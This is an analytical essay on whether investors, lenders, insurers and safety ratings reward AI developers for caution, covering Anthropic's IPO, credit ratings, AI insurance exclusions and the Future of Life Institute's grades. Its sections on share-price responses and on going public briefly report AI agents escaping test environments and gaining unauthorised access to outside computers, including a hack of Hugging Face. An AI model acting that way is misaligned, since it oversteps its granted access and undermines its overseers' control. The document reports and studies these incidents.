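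None of this deterred buyers. Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold far more shares than it first intended (WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026)). Orders reportedly came to about six times the number of shares available (Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*).

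Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so true demand was probably smaller than that. If it was three times the supply, buyers accounting for two-thirds of demand could have refused on safety grounds and Anthropic would still have sold every share at $83. A boycott by investors with 5 or 10 per cent of the money would not have changed how much Anthropic raised.

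It's harder to tell from the demand what investors thought about safety. Some may have thought Anthropic was the most careful developer and wanted to support it. Others may have thought the warnings were boilerplate, or that a disaster would ruin their other investments anyway. Analysts paid some attention to governance. In *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the prospectus came out, PitchBook gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance and expected the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. But PitchBook was mostly concerned with whether the company's structure would be clear, and an investor can want a clear structure without caring what the company's leaders do about safety.

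### Measuring how share prices respond to accidents

From July 2026, leading developers disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments. In the best known, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares during those months, so there were no share prices to show whether investors valued the companies less after the incidents. OpenAI later settled for a lower valuation than it had sought, but the reported reason was doubt about its growth.

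Now that Anthropic trades on the Nasdaq, researchers can use an event study to estimate what investors thought an incident would cost the company. They predict how much its shares would have moved on the day of the incident, given what the market did, and subtract that from the actual movement.

Researchers can reliably detect an incident's effect on a developer's share price only when the effect is large. In the earlier worked example, a developer's shares had a volatility of 35 per cent a year, or about 2.2 per cent a day, and a correlation of 0.6 with the market. Removing the market's movements leaves a daily volatility of about 1.8 per cent. A single fall then has to be about 3.5 per cent, or about $41 billion for a company worth $1.18 trillion, before researchers can rule out chance at the usual significance level. Averaging over 16 incidents would lower the threshold to about $10 billion,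 but the public would already have been exposed to those incidents.

Anthropic's shares were more volatile than that in their first week. They fell 8.5 per cent on their second day and another 6.5 per cent on 24 November, when they closed at $81.90. News reports focused on the company's spending and likely credit rating, and neither fall coincided with a reported accident, so the falls are not evidence that investors were judging the company's safety.

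Share-price reactions to delays are hard to interpret for the same reason. When a developer postpones a model for safety reasons, investors learn that it will earn less for a while, but also that it found a problem and was willing to act on it. A fall in the share price could reflect lost sales, fear of what the tests had found, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare safety delays with ordinary technical ones, and listed developers have not yet had enough of either.

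### What lenders charge for

Lenders have a stronger reason than shareholders to want caution. If a risky model succeeds, shareholders may double their money, while lenders get only the interest they agreed on. If it bankrupts the company, both can lose everything. So one might expect a credit rating, which measures how likely a borrower is to repay, to partly reflect safety practices.

There is little sign so far that investors and lenders consider safety when they assess AI developers. Kroll Bond Rating Agency gave Anthropic a BB+ in June 2026, one notch below the investment grade that many pension funds and insurers require. CoinGape's *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating* reports that the agency had only limited information, mainly revenue, adjusted operating income and the company's own forecasts. Bond managers expect the three largest agencies to give Anthropic a similar rating because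 it has committed to spend about $900 billion, mostly on computing (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (2026)). A portfolio manager at Impax, an asset manager that specialises in sustainable investment, said the company's commitments, short history and circular dealings with suppliers would decide the rating, and didn't mention safety (The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026)).

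SpaceX's AI division, xAI, got an F from the Future of Life Institute, which gave Anthropic the highest grade of any developer. Yet SpaceX has investment-grade ratings from all three large agencies, according to GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*. The agencies may be right about its ability to repay, since it also has a satellite business and $94 billion of cash to cover $66 billion of liabilities. If they considered safety practices at all, they evidently didn't find them bad enough to outweigh these strengths.

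An investment-grade credit rating would let Anthropic raise money in a market of about $8.6 trillion, compared with $1.7 trillion for riskier borrowers (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*). The rating also affects the interest rate on Anthropic's $15 billion credit line from a group of banks. The company would pay 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark with an A rating, and 1.25 points above it with a BBB-, the lowest investment grade.

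Banks could write a similar clause about safety. If Anthropic borrowed the full $15 billion, an interest rate lower by half a percentage point in return for allowing outside testing of every model would save it $75 million a year. Over the five-year loan, those savings would be worth about $300 million today at an 8 per cent discount rate. That wouldn't pay for the $2 billion delay in the earlier example, but it would pay for a lot of outside testing. Banks would have a reason to offer the lower rate, though, only if they believed that testing made repayment more likely.

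Guarantees weaken lenders' reason to examine an AI developer's safety practices. In one $35 billion deal to buy chips for Anthropic, the chips' designer, Broadcom, guaranteed everything except about $4.4 billion of junior debt. The guaranteed lenders charged 5.75 per cent interest, while those exposed to Anthropic's own credit charged 8.5 per cent. Seven-eighths of the money therefore came from lenders who had to assess Broadcom's ability to repay and had much less reason to look into how Anthropic tests its models.

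### What insurers will cover

Insurers could reward safety directly by charging careful developers less, just as they charge a factory less for fire insurance if it has sprinklers. But many insurers have refused to cover AI.

In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance, which covers a business when it injures someone or damages their property. One clause removes all cover for harm caused by generative AI, another removes cover only for claims such as defamation, and a third applies to finished products (National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*). By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law. AIG, W.R. Berkley and Great American had each asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims (aicentral's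 *The coverage gap*). Berkley's wording would apply to any "actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet.

An insurer that files an AI exclusion can choose whether to use it, so the 2,369 filings don't show how many businesses have lost cover. The exclusions apply mainly to businesses that use AI, and affect developers only if worried customers buy less AI.

As an incentive, these exclusions have the same flaw as refusing to invest in any AI developer. They apply to generative AI in general, so a business loses its cover however carefully its model was tested. The broad exclusion is sensible for insurers because they can't easily absorb thousands of claims at once when a widely used model fails, and they have no loss history from which to estimate how likely that is. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could, however, absorb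 a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company.

A few insurers sell cover for AI, and some set the price by testing how often the system makes mistakes in simulations. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* calls this a de facto audit. This pricing is the closest finance comes to charging according to how a model behaves, but the tests measure errors in normal use, so a model might pass them and still be dangerous if a criminal used it.

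The amounts are also very small. Munich Re, one of the largest companies in the business, covers up to $50 million of losses from a model's errors. A developer charged 5 per cent of that limit would pay $2.5 million a year, so even free insurance would be a trivial reward for safety work. The largest developers want billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

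The policies also have gaps. Bloomberg Law describes some that cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, which could leave a customer uninsured after an upgrade. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic says in its prospectus that developers can't fully control what a model produces, so an insurer that applied this exclusion strictly might never have to pay.

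Insurance could have more effect through developers' customers. A hospital that can get cover for using one model but not another has a reason to choose the first, and thousands of such decisions would substantially affect the developer's revenue. Insurers would have to distinguish between models instead of excluding them all, which would require test results or audits they trusted.

### Whether going public makes a developer more careful

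People who agree that AI is dangerous disagree about whether Anthropic's listing will help. Angela Huyue Zhang, writing in The Korea Times, expects that it will. She points out that Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computers in four incidents because Anthropic and a testing partner misunderstood each other and set up the test environments badly. Securities regulators have long made companies fix failures like these. She also thinks that ordinary people haven't united behind AI safety rules partly because accidents don't cost them anything directly, which would change once their pensions depended on AI developers.

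Marta Khomyn objected in CNA that telling investors about a risk helps only if they can price it and choose to avoid it. In her view, they can't price human extinction, and people with index funds can't easily avoid AI. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

Zhang is persuasive about the kind of failure she describes, but shareholders at Anthropic can't do much about it themselves, because they can't outvote the founders. They would have to ask governments, as voters and lobbyists, for the audits she wants. That could still be valuable, because officials in Washington may listen more to a pension fund with billions of dollars in AI developers than to a campaign group. But the same fund might just as easily lobby against a law that would slow the companies down,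 and Zhang accepts that heavy regulation could hurt their growth.

The financial pressure for speed is easier to see. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, 47 per cent more than in the quarter before. If a three-month delay to a new model cost it one quarter's growth at that pace, its next quarter's revenue would be about $8 billion lower. The loss would probably be smaller, because customers would keep increasing their use of the older models. But thezvi thinks Anthropic's growth had already slowed because rivals' models had improved relative to its own. The company's value implied by prediction markets fell by about 4 per cent on the third-quarter figures. This is one observation from a thin market, but it suggests that investors notice when a developer falls behind.

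Amodei argued on the day of the listing that the money made Anthropic freer, because a company in a stronger financial position can afford to do the right thing. His argument seems reasonable for the next year or so, since Anthropic has far more cash than it needs for the bills due within 12 months and could withstand a delay of several months without raising more money. Financial pressure should grow as its commitments fall due, with about $447.5 billion due by 2030.

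## What AI developers did after being rated, and what nine companies can show

Investors have hardly used safety ratings, so any effect on AI developers has probably come through reputation. The Future of Life Institute's index is the best place to look for such an effect, because the Institute has graded several of the same companies four times and told each of them what to improve. Its president, Max Tegmark, said the first edition was meant "not to shame anybody" but to give companies an incentive to improve. According to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, he hoped executives would treat it as universities treat the *U.S. News* rankings. Universities do work to climb those rankings, but not always by improving their teaching, and Columbia admitted in 2022 that it had supplied inaccurate figures.

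### Grades in four editions

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. The Institute added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. In early December 2026, it still listed the July 2026 edition as its latest.

| Developer | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
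| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
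| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Four of the six original companies score higher now than in 2024. OpenAI gained the most, 0.96 points, followed by Meta with 0.67. Z.ai and xAI score slightly lower. The average for the six rose from 1.25 to 1.74 by December 2025, then fell to 1.63. Nearly two-thirds of the rise came between the first two editions, when the Institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, so some of that early gain may be due to the new questions.

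### Practices that changed after the Institute's advice

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report dangers or misconduct and how the company will protect them. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only rated company that had published its full policy, and the Future of Life Institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to do the same. Anthropic promised later that year to publish one and had done so by June 2026, but the other three had not. In December 2025 the Institute gave the same advice to Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, and none had published a policy by June 2026 either.

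Anthropic had other reasons to publish its policy. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, putting the policy on a company's website is one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. Anthropic also had OpenAI's example to follow. Any of these could have led it to publish without the Institute's advice. But Google received the same advice, is subject to the same California law and signed the same European code, and it still has no public policy.

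Meta told the Institute that it was writing new rules for staff who want to report risks from AI. The rules will cover breaches of its safety framework and any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 uses the same phrase, so Meta probably based the rules on that law.

Companies made some of the other disclosures in response to incidents. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, two months before the first edition, after journalists revealed how far it had restricted criticism by former staff. xAI began publishing the standing instructions it gives its Grok models in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to them led Grok to make racially charged statements.

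Law also seems to explain much of what happened with safety frameworks. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute told xAI to improve its draft framework, and told Z.ai and DeepSeek to publish one. By December, xAI and Meta had published fuller frameworks, and the Institute repeated its advice to Z.ai and DeepSeek and gave it to Alibaba Cloud too. In June 2026 all five American-owned developers had a framework, while Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had none, although Z.ai had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. SB 53 requires the American companies to publish a framework, and the Institute itself connects their latest updates with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

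Meta is the company that the ratings most plausibly influenced. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute advised it to test its models more thoroughly, strengthen its internal oversight and answer the Institute's survey. Within six months, Meta had done more internal and outside testing, published a more detailed framework and answered the survey. But other events may also explain these changes. The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership, and SB 53 came into force during the same months.

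Bad publicity doesn't explain the difference between Meta and its rivals very well. The headline of *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) listed Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with the worst December 2025 grades. Meta's score then rose by 0.22, while the other two companies' scores each fell by more than half a point.

### Promises and practices that developers dropped

Some developers had promised to stop work on a model if it approached a stated level of danger. By July 2026, according to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned those promises. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. OpenAI's revised framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pauses in earlier versions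 of its framework.

Competition is the obvious explanation, since a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Publishing a policy is a much smaller sacrifice. The retreats suggest that developers value a better grade less than the freedom to keep up with their rivals. The ratings may still have had an effect, because developers might have weakened their promises sooner or further without them.

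Developers didn't always lose marks for weakening their promises. In the edition that criticised the weaker promises, Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, and Meta's from D+ to C-. OpenAI kept its C+, and only Google DeepMind's grade fell, from C+ to C. The new frameworks were more detailed in other ways, and reviewers could reasonably give credit for that. But a developer can then give up its most demanding promise and earn back the lost marks by writing more about everything else.

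Developers didn't always keep up the practices they were praised for, either. In July 2025 the Institute praised Anthropic for not training on users' data and for running the only trials with human participants to measure how much its models increased biological risks. By November, Anthropic had started training on users' conversations by default, and its latest risk assessment included no such trial. Anthropic's overall score still rose slightly, from 2.64 to 2.67. None of the nine developers ran such a trial for the models that the Institute graded in 2026.

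Tegmark is more optimistic. He told Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that taking part showed that companies cared. He may be right about the discussions, but outsiders can't check. Participation rose from three of seven companies in July 2025 to five of eight in December, then stayed at five when the Institute rated nine. In December the Institute advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to answer the survey, but only Meta did.

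xAI stopped answering in 2026, after taking part in both 2025 editions. Its parent, SpaceX, was preparing to go public when the Institute sent out the survey, and companies tend to say as little as possible at such times. But OpenAI, which filed for its own flotation in June, answered. The reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, so there may have been few people there to fill in the form.

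A company can also dispute the standard. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. A developer that believes this has little reason to change its conduct for a better grade.

### Testing whether grades rose or fell

Between December 2025 and July 2026, one grade rose (Meta's), four fell (OpenAI's, Z.ai's, xAI's and DeepSeek's) and three stayed the same. A sign test shows how easily chance could produce such an imbalance. It leaves out the unchanged grades and treats each of the others as a fair coin toss between a rise and a fall.

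If rises and falls were equally likely, five grade changes could come out in 32 ways. Six of these have at most one rise, and another six have at most one fall. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the actual one rise and four falls is 12/32, or 0.375, far above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. According to the Institute's text, OpenAI kept its C+. If so, there was one rise and three falls, and the probability is 0.625.

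This doesn't show that nothing changed, because the test could not have reached the threshold with only five changes. Even if all five grades had fallen, the probability would have been 2/32, or 0.0625.

Grades also hide the size of the changes. OpenAI's grade fell because its score dropped by 0.03, while Alibaba Cloud's score dropped by 0.11 and its grade stayed at D-. On the raw scores, seven of the eight companies fell and one rose. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 18/256, or about 0.07. That is closer to the significance threshold, but the sign test assumes that each company's change is independent of the others. The same panel graded them all, so slightly stricter grading could have lowered every score without any company becoming less careful.

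### The companies that answered the survey

In July 2026, the five companies that answered the survey were the five with the highest scores. They averaged 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that didn't answer. If five of the nine companies had answered at random, the chance of this result would have been one in 126. The top five were also the ones that answered in December 2025, when the chance was one in 56. Multiplying the two probabilities would exaggerate the evidence, because four of the five companies were the same both times.

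Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this doesn't show that ratings make developers safer. All nine companies received a rating, and the comparison is between those that filled in a form and those that didn't, so it can't show what any of them would have done without a rating.

The split doesn't even show that answering the survey makes a company safer. Answering is itself one of the indicators, worth about 0.07 points with equal weights. That is much less than the 1.25-point gap between the two groups' averages, but Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud. Without the points for answering, Z.ai would have fallen behind, and the companies that answered would no longer all have ranked above those that didn't. Chance alone would produce a split at least that close to perfect once in 63 tries.

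Survey answers also give the reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have. Google DeepMind has not published its whistleblowing policy but described it in the survey, and the Institute scored its quality at 5.6 out of 10, almost the same as Anthropic's 5.7. Companies that disclosed nothing got zero, even if they had good policies. If reviewers graded in proportion to that score, the answers on this one indicator could have added about 0.09 points to Google DeepMind's overall score. The survey has 35 questions, so the total gain from answering could be larger.

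A selection effect is probably the most important explanation. A developer with a large safety team has more to report and more people to report it. It may also expect a good grade, which would make it more willing to cooperate.

The 2025 editions make it less plausible that answering the survey has a large effect on a company's score. In July, only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu answered, and they ranked second, fourth and sixth out of seven (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They averaged 1.32, slightly less than the 1.46 of the companies that did not answer. Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to answer in the next edition, and their scores rose by an average of 0.18, compared with 0.27 for the other five.

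The latest edition shows the opposite pattern. Meta began answering and its score rose by 0.22, while xAI stopped and its score fell by 0.52. The other six companies with earlier scores lost 0.17 on average. Only one or two companies started or stopped answering each time, so a new chief scientist or a scandal at any of them could account for the whole difference.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

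Ideally, researchers would compare the rated developers with similar unrated ones. The study of Japan's index could make a comparison like this because it covered hundreds of companies, many of them too far from the cut-off to be motivated by it. But the Institute rates nearly every leading developer, so there are almost no others to compare them with. Smaller AI companies would be a poor substitute because they have less money and attract less attention from regulators and reporters.

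Developers also copy one another, which the Institute encourages. In July 2025 it advised companies to publish whistleblowing policies "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". If the Institute persuaded Anthropic to publish a policy, and a rival that had received no advice published one to keep up, a comparison of the two would show no effect. Copying could also make the index look more effective than it is, if a company that had received the same advice was in fact following a rival's example.

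The index's tests have changed between editions. In July 2025 the Institute told DeepSeek to fix its model's extreme vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The next edition dropped the index's two tests of resistance to attack and added a different set of benchmarks. DeepSeek's grade for current harms rose from D to D+, but because the tests changed, the higher grade doesn't show whether its model improved.

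Stanford's transparency index has the same problem. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The 2025 edition asked new questions and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the average could have fallen even if every company had published as much as before.

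The reviewers change too. Four people have served on all four of the Institute's panels, but between the last two editions, two reviewers left and one joined. If three reviewers give a company a C in a domain and a fourth gives it a B, its score there is 2.25. If the fourth reviewer then leaves, the score falls to 2.00 even though the company's conduct hasn't changed. Reviewers who stay may also expect more as models become more dangerous. A company that kept the same practices could then deserve a lower grade, because those practices would be less adequate.

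The Institute chooses companies mainly because their models are among the most capable, so the index could miss the most important response to a rating, which is slowing down to make models safer. A developer that did this might drop off the leaderboard and then out of the index, so its later grades would never appear. The Institute makes some allowance for this, as it did for DeepSeek, but over several years the companies left in the index will tend to be those that didn't slow down.

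### Better tests with so few companies

A rater could learn more by introducing its indicators in stages. Suppose it has a new recommendation for eight developers. It picks four at random, publishes its recommendation to them in January, and waits until July to give it to the rest. Because the groups were chosen at random, any large difference between them in July is probably due to the recommendation.

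A single recommendation would give a clear result only if the advice worked almost perfectly. If all four developers in the first group had followed it by July and none in the second had done the same unprompted, the probability of that split arising by chance would be one in 70. If only three in the first group had followed it, the probability would be one in 14, which isn't very convincing. To detect a smaller effect, the rater would need to repeat the draw for many practices. Suppose developers adopt 30 per cent of the practices that the rater publicly recommends and 10 per cent of those it doesn't. With nine developers, the rater would need about 14 practices for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more in practice, because a developer that follows one piece of advice is more likely to follow the next.

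One drawback of this design is that the rater would have to withhold some of its criticism for six months, which is easier to justify for a missing document than for a missing safeguard against biological weapons. Developers might also move staff to the practices the rater had criticized from those it had not yet mentioned. The advice would then seem to work even if total effort stayed the same, so researchers would have to track both sets of practices.

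Researchers can also track individual practices without the rater's help. For each one, they would record when every developer adopted it and compare those dates with the dates of the advice, new laws, incidents and rivals' decisions. Practices that no law requires would be the most informative. In July 2026, for example, the Institute began grading how developers control military use of their models. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on such use. If researchers record the current policies, they can see whether any developer tightens its policy before the next edition, and whether something in the news explains the change better than the grading does. An auditor with access to confidential records could test Tegmark's claim directly by checking whether managers discussed the index before they made the decision.

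Researchers should choose which practices to study before they know how developers responded. In the index's two 2025 editions, the Institute advised seven companies to publish a whistleblowing policy, three to publish a safety framework and three to answer the survey. By June 2026, developers had followed two of these 13 recommendations. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's whistleblowing policy and Meta's survey answers would miss this and conclude that the index works well. The 13 leave out most of the Institute's other recommendations, some of which are too vague to score.

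It would also help if the Institute published the exact requirements for a B in each domain a year before applying them. If the grade motivates developers, those just below the cut-off should improve more than those far below it or already above it, as happened in Japan. Very few companies would be near any one cut-off, but grading nine developers in six domains would give 54 chances for a developer to be near one. Researchers could also check whether developers did just enough to pass and then stopped. If a large fund promised to buy shares in any listed developer that reached a B, but limited the promise to some of the domains, the same test could show whether money adds anything to the effect of the grade.
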